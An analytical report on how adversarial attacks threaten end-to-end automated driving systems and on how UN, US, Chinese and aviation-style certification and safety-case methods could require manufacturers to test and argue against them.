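Repeating the attack tests for each release requires many runs. If an attack fails on all ten test routes, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a success. With 20 known attacks, that makes 6,000 runs per release, or about 170 hours of simulated driving at 100 seconds a run. A manufacturer could spread this over many computers, so the computing time is a poor reason to skip the tests.

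### How far the results apply to cars on the road

A carmaker could reply that these are simulator results, that the researchers often had more access than a real attacker would, and that deployed cars have safety checks outside the model.

The first point is partly right, because the teams simulated the interference and the models are probably weaker than production software. Several models that failed most turns in Gao and colleagues' tests come from the same research field as the models attacked here, and a car that cannot turn reliably would not be ready for certification. Attacks on such models show which kinds of failure to test for, but not how often a production car would fail.

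The attacks require very different levels of access. Someone who can insert images into the camera feed has already broken into the car and might be able to do worse by other means. The attack in *Beyond Crash* requires only a vehicle with a screen and a suitable set of patterns. Manufacturers also can't depend on model weights staying secret. NVIDIA released the Alpamayo models openly, openpilot is open source, and Tencent's researchers gained full administrative access to a Tesla's Autopilot computer in 2019. A certifier should assume that an attacker can obtain the weights unless the manufacturer shows otherwise, as Breier and Hou recommend for information about hardware.

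The best evidence on checks outside the model concerns openpilot, a driver-assistance system with an end-to-end design that owners can add to more than 300 car models. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, ran its software in a simulator with automatic emergency braking, limits on commands and a simulated driver. They inserted errors as large as those adversarial patches had caused in earlier research, rather than showing the software altered images.

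Emergency braking helped most when it had independent sensors. Chen and colleagues note that in some cars it relies on the same camera predictions that the attacker has corrupted, and that some cars switch it off while the driver-assistance system is active. The limits on commands block acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking harder than 3.5 m/s². They have no effect when the system fails to detect the vehicle ahead and the car keeps its speed, which is within the limits.

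Attacks on steering were harder to counter than attacks on speed. Very alert simulated drivers prevented notably more of the resulting accidents, but an automated driving system has no such driver. The checks also interfered with one another, so a manufacturer has to test them together. The carmaker's reply is therefore convincing only if the checks have their own sensors, cover steering as well as braking, and work without a person.

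The openpilot study comes closest to an attack test on an end-to-end system in everyday use, but it was a simulation with inserted errors. The altered-sign tests on production cars measured whether the cars displayed a sign, not how a learned policy drove. The 2019 experiment with stickers on the road took place before Tesla switched to a single network. There appear to be no published closed-loop attack tests on Tesla's current software or on any end-to-end ADS carrying passengers.

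An approval authority could ask the manufacturer for this evidence instead of waiting for outside researchers to produce it. The manufacturer would give testers the model's weights and have them run closed-loop attacks on the exact version it intends to release, once with the checks outside the model switched on and once with them off. Comparing the results would show how much of the car's resistance to attack comes from the model and how much from the checks.

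## UN Regulation No. 185: approving driverless systems through a safety case

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN forum behind Regulation No. 155, adopted the first global rules for approving an ADS. There are two texts with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Both require the manufacturer to argue in a safety case that its system is safe, and they set few pass/fail thresholds. An authority could use the safety case to ask how a learned driving policy behaves under attack, but it is less clear that the rules require the authority to do so.

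Carmakers wanted common rules because they feared that a vehicle developed for one market could be blocked from others, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. The forum also updated around 90 older regulations to cover vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

### When the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 was still a draft in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of them object. No authority can therefore grant an approval under it before the end of January 2027. The day after the vote, Alvarez (2026) wrote in *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles* that the rules would probably take effect in about a month, which was too early for Regulation No.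 185. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation yet, is not bound by it.

By contrast, the forum's vote establishes a GTR at once, but it binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into its own law. Countries that have joined the 1998 agreement on GTRs are expected to start that process, and a country that decides it cannot adopt the text must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

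### What the manufacturer has to show

The rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task within stated operating conditions. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that this includes cars that drive themselves in some situations but need a person to take over when asked, known as Level 3 on SAE's scale. The manufacturer has four main duties:

- It must run a safety management system, meaning processes for managing safety over the whole life of the ADS, and have it independently audited.
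- It must test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and show that its simulations are credible.
- It must write a safety case for the authority to review.
- It must monitor the cars in service, record data on board and report significant safety events.

In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

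A safety case has an advantage over a fixed set of tests in dealing with attacks. If the regulation prescribed ten altered road signs, manufacturers would train their models on those ten and attackers would design different ones. A safety case can cover any attack researchers have published by the time of approval. Authorities may also question the manufacturer's choice of test scenarios, which must cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

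The disadvantage is that the result depends on the assessor. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that only accept another country's approval. The United Kingdom replied that they apply only to the authority granting the approval. If one authority never asks about attacks, the others will normally still have to recognise its approval, as they do under Regulation No. 155.

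According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom in September listed requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. It asked whether the assessment chapter should be aligned, simplified or removed. A workshop open to all the forum's participants began meeting in October to share experience of applying the rules, and may propose amendments.

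### The competent and careful driver

The central principle, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), is that an ADS must pose no unreasonable safety risk and must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Wording proposed in July 2026 for the accompanying guidance treats this driver as a general concept, and manufacturers must explain how they apply it. They may compare the ADS with data on human drivers, specify how it should behave, or combine the two. The proposed guidance does not presume that either approach is better.

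The standard deals with altered road signs better than Regulation No. 155, under which a manufacturer could argue that altered signs are not a cyber threat. A competent driver would recognise a stop sign with stickers on it and stop. A car that drives past it has performed below the required level, regardless of who put the stickers there or why. The manufacturer doesn't have to cover tricks that would also fool a careful driver.

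Comparison with human drivers works less well for attacks that have no human equivalent, such as a forged braking command. A manufacturer that relies on crash statistics could meet the standard and leave such attacks out, because human crash records contain practically none.

Suppose, for illustration, that competent drivers have one serious crash per million hours and an ADS has half as many. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, covers a million hours daily and so avoids about 183 serious crashes a year. About 42,000 of the cars are running at any moment. If an attacker disabled the brakes on all of those at once and 1% crashed seriously, there would be about 420 serious crashes, more than the fleet avoids in two years. This risk would not have shown up in the crash rate from ordinary driving.

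### Whether the safety case must cover attackers

Published accounts of the two texts describe their cyber security provisions only in general terms. Inside Global Tech reports that systems "must incorporate cybersecurity and software update capabilities". AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), from a company that sells vehicle security products, describes cyber security as a responsibility over the vehicle's whole life, consistent with Regulations No. 155 on cyber security and No. 156 on software updates. Neither account mentions a duty to argue in the safety case that the ADS can withstand a deliberate attack, or a provision specifically against unauthorised control of the car.

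A manufacturer could therefore try to cover attacks in its safety case with a one-line citation of its approval under Regulation No. 155. That would avoid assessing the same protections twice and leave the work to security specialists, who may not be the people reviewing a safety case about merging and pedestrians.

But the general standard, that the ADS be free from unreasonable safety risk, makes no exception for risks that an attacker causes, so a safety case that leaves out a known way to make the ADS crash is incomplete. The better reading is that the manufacturer may cite Regulation No. 155 for what that approval examined, such as the protection of keys, messages and updates, and must argue the rest itself. That includes attacks through what the cameras see and through the fleet operator's computers, which Regulation No. 155 covers poorly or not at all. The manufacturer must also show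 that the remaining risk is acceptable, because Regulation No. 155 sets no limit on it.

The question matters more for the GTR because countries outside the UN type-approval system may have no Regulation No. 155 approval for a manufacturer to cite. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United States asked that the GTR cover cyber security if the UN Regulation did. In April 2026, the UN's cyber security group reviewed the GTR's cyber and software requirements.

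An approval authority could settle this without waiting for an amendment by telling applicants that it will treat a published attack on a comparable system as a foreseeable condition and expect the safety case to address it.

### Getting control back from the system

As an example of a safeguard against foreseeable misuse, Inside Global Tech cites disabling the manual controls while the ADS is active. This makes sense for a drunk passenger who grabs the wheel, but if an attacker took control of the vehicle, it would also stop a sober passenger from intervening.

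Proposals made in October 2026 by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council could have a similar effect. They seek clearer rules for handing control from the ADS to a person. In cars that can drive without a person ready to take over, the ADS would begin the handover only after judging that the user is available to drive. During the handover, it could increase its control again if the vehicle was responding unsafely.

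Both rules assume that the ADS is trustworthy and the person may not be. This is usually safer, because a half-awake passenger at motorway speed is a frequent danger, whereas only researchers are known to have taken over a moving car remotely. But an attacker who controls the driving computer could make it report that the user is unavailable and refuse the request.

The conflict is similar to the one over automatic stops, where an attacker can exploit a protection against faults. One way to reduce it is a stop button wired to a backup that doesn't depend on the driving computer. Passengers could misuse that too, so the button should bring the car to a controlled stop at the roadside without letting them steer. A manufacturer that disables manual controls could be asked to explain in its safety case how anyone aboard would stop a car whose driving computer had been compromised.

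### Reporting an attack

A guidance and interpretation document, due for adoption in March 2027, will explain how to apply both texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises the May 2026 draft, describes it as adding no obligations. But manufacturers and authorities will use its examples to decide which events to report.

One proposal for the July 2026 meeting would change the examples of reportable cyber security incidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with "Any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU" and delete "ADS control channel manipulated". It would also specify that reporting must align with Regulation No. 155 in countries that apply it. The meeting accepted many changes to the guidance on reporting, but its published summary does not mention this one specifically.

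The new wording is broader in one respect, because a manufacturer would have to report a threat before anyone had exploited it. Fiat Chrysler knew of the Jeep's open port long before the recall, but the old wording would not have required a report, since nobody was known to have compromised a car. The new wording arguably would, although a company could reply that the port was in the radio, which was not a safety-relevant ECU. The new wording could also produce too many reports. Researchers can disclose dozens of flaws at a single contest, and an authority that receives every identified threat could miss the few that let an attacker reach the steering.

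It covers less in another respect. Someone who logs in at a fleet operator's workstation and sends the cars valid commands has manipulated a control channel, but need not have compromised any ECU, because each one responds to a valid command as it should. The manufacturer could still report the event as a threat to the ECUs that receive the commands, but the deleted example made the duty to report clear. An altered road sign fits neither wording, so it would have to qualify under the general rules on safety events.

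Aligning Regulation No. 185 with Regulation No. 155 avoids two conflicting procedures, but No. 155's annual reporting is too slow for an attack that can spread across a fleet.

Monitoring may also fail to notice an attack. In October the European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators, which are measurable signs of how safely an ADS drives. Researchers tested such measures on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832.

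These results are useful for ordinary danger, but they concern cars that come too close to something. In the simulated attack where a vehicle with a screen leads the victim car to another destination, the car keeps driving smoothly, so neither measure would change. Indicators of attack would need different data, such as the number of rejected messages or how often what the camera detects doesn't match the map.

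GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Commission also suggested that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, and that the rules divide duties between operators and manufacturers. Of the October proposals, the recovery plan comes closest to addressing the danger of one attack reaching many cars. To be useful in an attack, the plan must allow for the possibility that the attacker controls the channel the company would use to stop or update its cars.

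### One driving system in many makes of car

Regulation No. 185 currently has authorities approve a vehicle together with its ADS. The United Kingdom and its approval authority have begun to consider whether a supplier could obtain approval for the ADS alone, as a separate technical unit, as suppliers of some other vehicle parts do. Authorities would then not have to repeat the same assessment for each vehicle type. The paper also lists drawbacks: the requirements are difficult to split, a supplier might withhold information, and legal responsibility would be unclear.

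Attacks raise two further objections. An attacker who finds a weakness in an ADS installed in ten brands can use it against all ten fleets. Some weaknesses also appear only when parts are combined. An approval of the Jeep's radio alone, for example, might have found nothing wrong. The paper suggests keeping some validation in the vehicle, and that validation should include attacks that start from the vehicle's other units.

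### Japan's steps for end-to-end systems

Neither text has special rules for end-to-end systems. In October 2026 Japan proposed a way to consider them, in three steps:

1. Identify the main issues that end-to-end driving raises.
2. Discuss and organise those issues, including possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems.
3. Consider concrete amendments based on the conclusions.

Japan says the technology responds flexibly to traffic and costs less because it depends less on high-definition maps. It is concerned that engineers have limited insight into the model's decisions, that results are hard to reproduce and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. GlobalAutoRegs' summary does not list attacks among these concerns, but a possible attacker makes each of them worse. After a crash, investigators would have to tell an ordinary misjudgement from one that somebody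 provoked, without a reliable explanation of the model's decisions. Depending less on stored maps saves money, but it also weakens one of the better defences against an attack that hides a stop sign.

Regulators have good reason to proceed step by step. Researchers began publishing many closed-loop attacks on these models only in 2026, and tested almost all of them in simulators. Rules based on that evidence could lock in the wrong tests. The second step could add closed-loop attack tests as a requirement specific to end-to-end systems.

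The argument against an amendment is the delay. The working group that would draft it, known as ADS2, first meets from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Regulation No. 185 passed the working party in January 2026 and can enter into force in January 2027 at the earliest, so at the same pace an amendment would apply from about January 2030. By then, authorities could have been approving end-to-end cars under the general rules for three years. ADS2 must also keep its proposals performance-based and technology-neutral, which is hard to reconcile with requirements for one kind of architecture. Drafters could avoid this conflict by applying the requirement to any ADS in which an error in one model can determine the car's path.

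Until there are rules for end-to-end systems, the safety case can partly serve the same purpose. The manufacturer of such a system still has to explain how it knows that the car is safe, and that explanation is weak if it cannot tell why the car turned left.

### The Dutch plan for model updates

The Netherlands proposed a different remedy at a meeting of the UN forum's AI group on 26 and 27 October. Manufacturers would run an AI management system alongside those they already have for safety, cyber security and software updates. The new system would cover data, model development, testing, control of changes and monitoring in operation. The proposal would regulate AI through a company's processes, so it would not require test procedures for particular AI products or a new approval when a model is updated. The Netherlands bases the proposal on standards including ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC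 42001, the general standard for managing AI.

For dealing with attacks, the best argument for the plan is that it lets manufacturers fix weaknesses quickly. When someone publishes a pattern that makes a driving model brake for a phantom sign, every car with that model is exposed until the manufacturer retrains it. If each retrained version had to wait for a new approval, cars would drive with known weaknesses for longer, and manufacturers would have a reason to hold fixes back and release them together. It also makes sense to audit control of training data, because someone who can tamper with the data can plant a weakness that ordinary tests won't reveal.

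One objection to relying on process audits is that they do not show how the new model behaves, and retraining can make it vulnerable to attacks that failed on the previous version. A company could follow sound procedures and still release a model that is easier to mislead, without its auditors finding anything wrong.

The two positions are compatible if an update can skip a new approval only after passing a set of attack tests agreed in advance. Testing a release against 20 known attacks takes roughly 170 hours of simulated driving. A hundred simulators running in parallel would finish in under two hours, so testing would hardly slow an urgent fix. The authority should be able to rerun the tests on the released version and add attacks the manufacturer has not seen, because otherwise the manufacturer would soon be training its system to pass the agreed tests.

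Some updates should still need a new approval. If a manufacturer replaces the model's architecture, removes a sensor or lets the car drive in new conditions, the old safety case no longer describes the system. The working group's list of topics for its next phase already includes system updates and the thresholds at which they matter, so that phase is the natural time to decide which updates need a new approval.

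### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no authority has to review a safety case before sale. No federal safety rule for ADS is in force. NHTSA published the draft GTR for comment in January 2026 and asked about its technical merit, any conflict with existing US standards, its effect on innovation, and supporting data. It didn't ask specifically about attacks, though commenters could raise them.

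SAFE, an American energy security group, argued that the GTR's rules on data access and reporting could create security weaknesses by opening paths to surveillance, forced disclosure and reverse engineering. It urged NHTSA to keep to a "minimal viable dataset". A database of every reported weakness in driverless cars would be valuable to an attacker, but an authority that receives no data cannot notice that several manufacturers are seeing the same attack. Strictly controlling who can read the reports addresses the risk better than collecting less data about attacks.

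NHTSA is meanwhile updating its voluntary guidance on ADS. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and will take comments for a year, possibly longer, while it releases draft chapters one at a time. GlobalAutoRegs lists fifteen potential chapters, including the safety case, the safety management system, remote assistance, advanced testing methods and data monitoring. None has cyber security in its title. NHTSA could still cover attacks in several chapters, and the one on remote assistance would almost have to address who is at the other end of the connection. But if the subject is spread over several chapters, NHTSA could easily leave gaps by assuming in each that another covers it. A separate chapter would be safer, and there is time to ask for one before the comment period ends.

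Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes several bills in Congress that could create a federal framework for automated vehicles and reform how NHTSA exempts vehicles from its standards. For now, the agency's main power over an attack is to treat the weakness as a safety defect and seek a recall, as it did in the Jeep case. It can do this only after the cars are on the road, and the Jeep recall took almost two years to reach nearly every vehicle.

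### China

China has gone further than the United States by making its rules mandatory. Its national standard GB 44721:2026 was published on 30 July, the same day as the UN's notification. It covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 automation or with Level 4, which doesn't need a person ready to take over. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

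One of those details shows how a more specific rule affects an attacker's options. If the person responsible for taking over from a Level 3 system doesn't, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. The UN texts are less specific. In the October discussions, Canada was still proposing to list the possible stopping places (in lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot) and require the ADS to choose among them.

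The Chinese rule makes it harder to use a driverless car as a roadblock, because an attacker who only prevents a handover would leave the car at the side of the road. To stop it in a live lane, the attacker has to cause a severe failure, for example by cutting off the sensors the car needs to change lanes. The protection depends on how well those sensors are separated from whatever the attacker can reach, which a test that injects a single random fault would not measure.

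## Proposals for safety cases that assume an attacker

UN Regulation No. 185 requires the maker of an ADS to write a safety case, but it may not require an argument that the system can withstand an attacker. Safety engineers have proposed ways to write a safety case that covers attacks. There is a precedent in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has dealt with electronic attack when certifying aircraft since 2009.

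### UL 4600 and its security plan

UL 4600 is a standard from the US safety organisation UL for evaluating the safety case of a vehicle that drives itself without human supervision. It lists the topics a case must address but sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk. Taxi companies and makers of automated vehicles have used it to write safety cases, according to ULSE, UL's standards body.

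The third edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) leaves the details of information security out of scope, but it requires a security plan and attention to security questions that may arise only in autonomous vehicles. Physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, are in scope, and so are foreseeable misuse and abuse. GlobalSpec's summary also lists malicious physical acts by people such as pedestrians and other road users.

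Putting stickers on a stop sign to mislead a car is a malicious physical act, so a UL 4600 safety case should cover it, even though a manufacturer could argue that it falls outside UN Regulation No. 155. A forged braking command belongs in the security plan, whose contents UL 4600 largely leaves open. A manufacturer could therefore explain in detail how its car handles a scratched lens but address a stolen signing key only by citing the security plan.

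UL 4600 covers fleet operators better than Regulation No. 155, which places duties only on the vehicle manufacturer. A UL 4600 case covers an "item" that includes any infrastructure, services and support processes that affect the vehicle's safety, so a robotaxi company's control room is part of the case.

According to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, one assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team judge its technical substance. The auditor can confirm that a security plan exists and that each claim has supporting evidence, but the standard doesn't require anyone outside the company to try to break into the car.

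### Security-informed safety and Assurance 2.0

In 2013 Robin Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud proposed security-informed safety in a paper subtitled *If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe*. They start from an ordinary safety case and ask how security would affect each part. Some parts, such as those on the supply chain, on events after deployment and on protections that weaken as attackers improve, need more support as a result. A British code of practice from 2018, PAS 11281, applies the idea to connected vehicles.

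If two braking channels accept the same signing key and the company records this only in a separate security document, the safety case still contains an unqualified claim that the channels fail independently. This is the best reason for putting attacks into the safety case itself.

Bloomfield later developed Assurance 2.0 with the computer scientist John Rushby. An Assurance 2.0 safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, with side claims that justify individual steps in the reasoning. It also lists defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. Its writers must answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. This approach suits security because an attacker also looks for reasons why a claim is false.

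The method aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement that the system is safe. A claim about a bolt might meet that standard, but a claim about attackers probably cannot, because people keep publishing new attacks. A manufacturer can therefore defend, at most, a claim that holds for a limited time.

An early application to a driverless car comes from the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve, whose AV2.0 system uses a single neural network for the whole driving task. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) split the claim that the car is acceptably safe into phases for requirements, testing and the period after deployment. They divided these three phases into 15 stages, such as test planning and incident handling. For each stage, they asked which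 people, tools, methods, materials and organisation were involved and how to measure the quality of each.

The case study works through three parts of this structure. In the testing part, the evidence that staff are suitable is their CVs, which the company checks against criteria for each role. Security appears mainly after deployment, when the company monitors for intrusion attempts, repeats its TARA and issues security patches.

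The structure makes it hard to forget a stage of development, but a manufacturer could complete it without anyone having attacked the car. The same template could address this if the requirements phase included claims about what an attacker must not be able to do, and the testing phase included evidence from people who tried to do those things.

### How aviation certifies against attack

The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) uses the term "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction" for an electronic attack. It defines this as human action that could affect the aircraft through unauthorised access to the aircraft's information or system interfaces. The definition includes malware but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming.

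Aircraft makers usually follow an airworthiness security process that two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, publish as DO-326A and ED-202A. The analysis that the FAA expects has five steps:

1. Identify the threat conditions connected with the aircraft's systems, architecture and interfaces.
2. Assess how severe the effect of each one would be.
3. Assess how likely it is that someone could exploit the weakness.
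4. Add protections, in several layers if necessary.
5. Write the instructions that airlines must follow to keep those protections working.

The second and third steps resemble a TARA, but the FAA reviews the analysis as part of aircraft certification. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a July report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the process. The manufacturer gives the FAA its risk assessment, and FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture. The manufacturer must reduce every potential risk to the FAA's satisfaction, then demonstrate the protections on a prototype with all systems installed. The FAA approves the test plans and reviews the results. Under UN rules, by contrast, separate approvals cover an ADS's cyber security and its driving safety.

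The FAA applies these requirements through "special conditions", which are rules for a single aircraft design with features the general rules do not cover. The agency issued 68 of them on cyber security from 2013 to 2022. Its European counterpart, EASA, added equivalent requirements to its general certification specifications in July 2020.

The United States has been slower. An advisory committee took up the subject in 2014 and made recommendations in 2016, and in 2018 Congress told the FAA to consider them. The FAA proposed a general rule in August 2024 and took comments until 21 October. By 1 June 2026 it had not sent a final version to the White House budget office, according to *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026), and in July GAO still described the rule as proposed. The FAA continues to issue special conditions, including one on 1 June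 for a Boeing 757-200 with new Honeywell electronics.

The delay has done less harm than it might seem, because the proposed rule would largely codify the special conditions. A car approval authority could likewise set conditions covering deliberate attack for each ADS without waiting for the UN to amend its regulations.

### Where cars differ from aircraft

One difference is that car fleets are larger, so an attacker who finds one weakness can reach many more cars than aircraft of a single type. The FAA handles about 44,000 flights a day, whereas by the earlier estimate about 58,000 of the recalled Jeeps were on the road at any moment.

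Attackers can also get physical access to cars more easily than to aircraft. The FAA leaves physical sabotage of aircraft, such as cutting wiring, to other federal agencies, and airports control who can get close enough to do it. Anyone can buy a car, take it apart and extract its cryptographic keys at home, so a car's security analysis must cover attacks that require physical access.

Airlines also do more to maintain security than car owners do. If an aircraft's protection depends on the operator, the airline must run a network security programme, under FAA monitoring, that covers access control and incident response. When authorities find a weakness in aircraft already in service, they can order a repair. In February 2026 the FAA required locks on the network interfaces of certain Bombardier aircraft, a year after Canada's authority had acted on the problem, according to National Law Review's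 *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). Private car owners will not run such a programme, so the carmaker has to send updates over the air, which makes the update service a target. A robotaxi company is more like an airline, and requiring it to run its own security programme would close much of the gap in Regulation No. 155's coverage of fleet operators.

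GAO reports no successful cyberattack on the electronics that control aircraft, which is reassuring but no more conclusive than the Jeep's three years without an incident.

The aviation precedent is least useful for attacks through sensors. It offers a model for protecting a car's networks but no ready method for protecting what the car's cameras see. GAO's second *Aviation Cybersecurity* report (September 2026) found that the FAA had not completed its assessments of spoofing and jamming, and that pilots' text-message systems were vulnerable to false messages. Someone could, for instance, send a fraudulent cancellation of a flight's clearance. An altered road sign would similarly give a car false information.

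### A claim about steering and braking

An attack-aware safety case might include the claim that no single remote compromise can command steering or braking outside a fixed safe envelope. No one can test this claim until its terms are defined.

A single remote compromise begins when an attacker without physical access gains full control of one component or credential, such as the head unit or an operator's password. It includes everything the attacker can alter from there. The Jeep attack, which went from the head unit to the gateway chip, therefore counts as one compromise.

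A separate checker enforces the envelope, a set of limits on the car's motion that the driving model cannot change. In the design that Salako and Muhammad use as their reference, a learned system proposes how the car should move, a checker allows or rejects the proposal, and a fallback system takes over after a rejection.

Let R(c) be everything an attacker can alter after taking control of component or credential c. The claim requires that, for every remotely reachable c, R(c) excludes the checker's software, its limits, its sensor data, and any route to the steering or brakes that bypasses the checker.

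The limits themselves are harder to choose than they look. Suppose the checker caps only how sharply the car may steer. A car 1.9 m wide in a lane 3.7 m wide has 0.9 m of room on each side. With a sideways acceleration of a, it crosses the line after

t = √(2 × 0.9 m / a).

With a cap of 3 m/s² on lateral acceleration, an attacker can put the car into the next lane in about 0.8 seconds. Even a cap of 1 m/s², about what an ordinary lane change needs, lets the attacker cross the line in 1.3 seconds. Any cap loose enough for normal driving therefore permits a collision. Limits on commands also don't prevent a collision when the car fails to brake, because a car that keeps a steady speed towards a stationary lorry breaks none of them. The envelope also needs a clearance rule that forbids the car to move into occupied space, and the checker can apply that rule only if it can detect the car's surroundings.

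The claim then divides into five subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. A car that stays within the envelope is acceptably safe | Analysis for each speed and road type; closed-loop tests in which an attacker commands the worst motion the envelope allows |
| 2. Every steering and braking command passes through the checker | Network and wiring plans; tests on a complete car that send commands from every other unit |
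| 3. The checker applies the limits correctly | Proof or thorough testing of its rules; hardware failure rates; separate counts of missed and needless interventions |
| 4. No remote compromise can alter the checker or its inputs | A list of every shared key, sensor, network and service tool; attack tests by people outside the project |
| 5. Subclaims 2 to 4 remain true in service | Records of every update; a check of the checker's software at each start |

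A side claim is that the list of remote entry points is complete. A list of only the Jeep's intended connections, for example, would have missed its open port. The evidence for this claim should include a search of both the finished car and its design documents.

Subclaim 3 needs separate counts because the two kinds of error help an attacker in different ways. A missed intervention lets the car follow a dangerous command, and a needless one stops the car. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious, if operating records do not distinguish the two. In their worked illustration, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions with two errors of each kind. At ten decisions a second, even this low error rate means two missed interventions in 83 minutes, although such errors would probably come in clusters.

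Counting needless interventions is also difficult. If the checker brakes and no collision follows, engineers can't tell from the outcome alone whether braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct, usually in a simulator, what the car would have done otherwise, and the answer depends on the simulation.

### Which defeaters a separate checker answers

Suppose the checker follows written rules, runs on its own processor and sits directly in front of the steering and brake controllers.

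| Defeater | Does the checker answer it? |
|---|---|
| An attacker controls the driving computer and commands a sharp swerve | Yes |
| An altered scene makes the driving model plan a path into another car | Yes, if the checker detects that car with its own sensors |
| A forged command enters the network between the checker and the brakes | No |
| One signing key covers the software of both the driving computer and the checker | No |
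| The checker relies on the same cameras as the driving model | Only for the fixed limits, not for the clearance rule |
| A malicious update replaces the driving model | Yes |
| A malicious update replaces the checker or widens its limits | No |
| An attacker provokes the checker into stopping the car | No, the checker creates this problem |
| An attacker leads the car smoothly to the wrong destination | No |

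The checker resolves defeaters in which the attacker corrupts only the driving system. It does not resolve those in which the attacker gains access to something the checker and the driving system share, or can cause harm while the vehicle stays within the envelope.

Giving the checker its own signing key solves the problem of a shared key if different people control the two keys and keep them in different places. If one server holds both, an attacker can still get them with one break-in.

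The shared cameras need to be backed up by separate sensors. Radar or lidar can detect a solid obstacle without identifying it, so simple rules can use the data. An attacker might make a lidar detect an obstacle that isn't there, which would stop the car. A second neural network that uses the same images would be a poor substitute for separate sensors. Ullrich and colleagues list the effect of redundant AI models on safety as an open research question.

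Updates to the checker are the hardest case. A maker could allow them only through a cable in a workshop, so that an attacker could not use remote updates to change the checker. But repairing a flaw in the checker could then be as slow as the Jeep recall. This is a reasonable trade-off for robotaxis that return to a depot every day. For private cars, the maker could keep remote updates but require two separate organisations to approve them. Either way, the checker should be small enough that it rarely needs changing.

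The word "single" is also open to challenge. Safety engineers often plan for one failure at a time because two independent failures in the same hour are very unlikely, but an attacker who has broken into one system can deliberately look for a second. The claim therefore sets a minimum standard for the design and does not show that a patient attacker will fail. The safety case should list the chance that such an attacker succeeds as an accepted remaining risk. It should also include separate arguments about attackers with physical access and those who manipulate the road scene, because the claim does not fully cover either.

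### Attack tests by outsiders

Under Regulation No. 155, an authority tests a sample of the manufacturer's documented protections. It could instead commission a team from outside the company to attack the car before approval, and give that team the source code, the model weights and a fixed number of working days.

Researchers at the supplier ZF, the German Federal Office for Information Security and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik have tried a version of this for a single component. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, proposes 50 requirements for auditing AI in vehicles. One is that a system's error must stay within an allowed worst case, including under attack. The researchers mark this one "highly recommended" at every ASIL, from A to D, and they tried three of the 50 requirements on a network that recognises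 traffic signs.

They rate the worst-case requirement as highly testable but say it needs major work to adapt to each new use. An auditor of a sign recogniser has to decide which alterations to try and how many errors to allow, and neither decision carries over to a system that outputs steering commands. They chose sign recognition partly because a practical first trial needed a fairly simple use case.

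The strongest argument for outside testing is that it can expose a wrong feasibility rating, because a successful attack settles any dispute over the analyst's assumptions. A failed attack shows only that a particular team did not succeed in the time it had, so approval documents should record the team's access and effort along with the result. Testers should answer to the authority even if the manufacturer pays them, since a company that chooses its own attackers may prefer those who test less aggressively.

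### Evidence that expires

Attack tests go out of date for the same reasons feasibility ratings do. One remedy is to give each piece of attack evidence an expiry date, after which the manufacturer must repeat the test or withdraw the claim.

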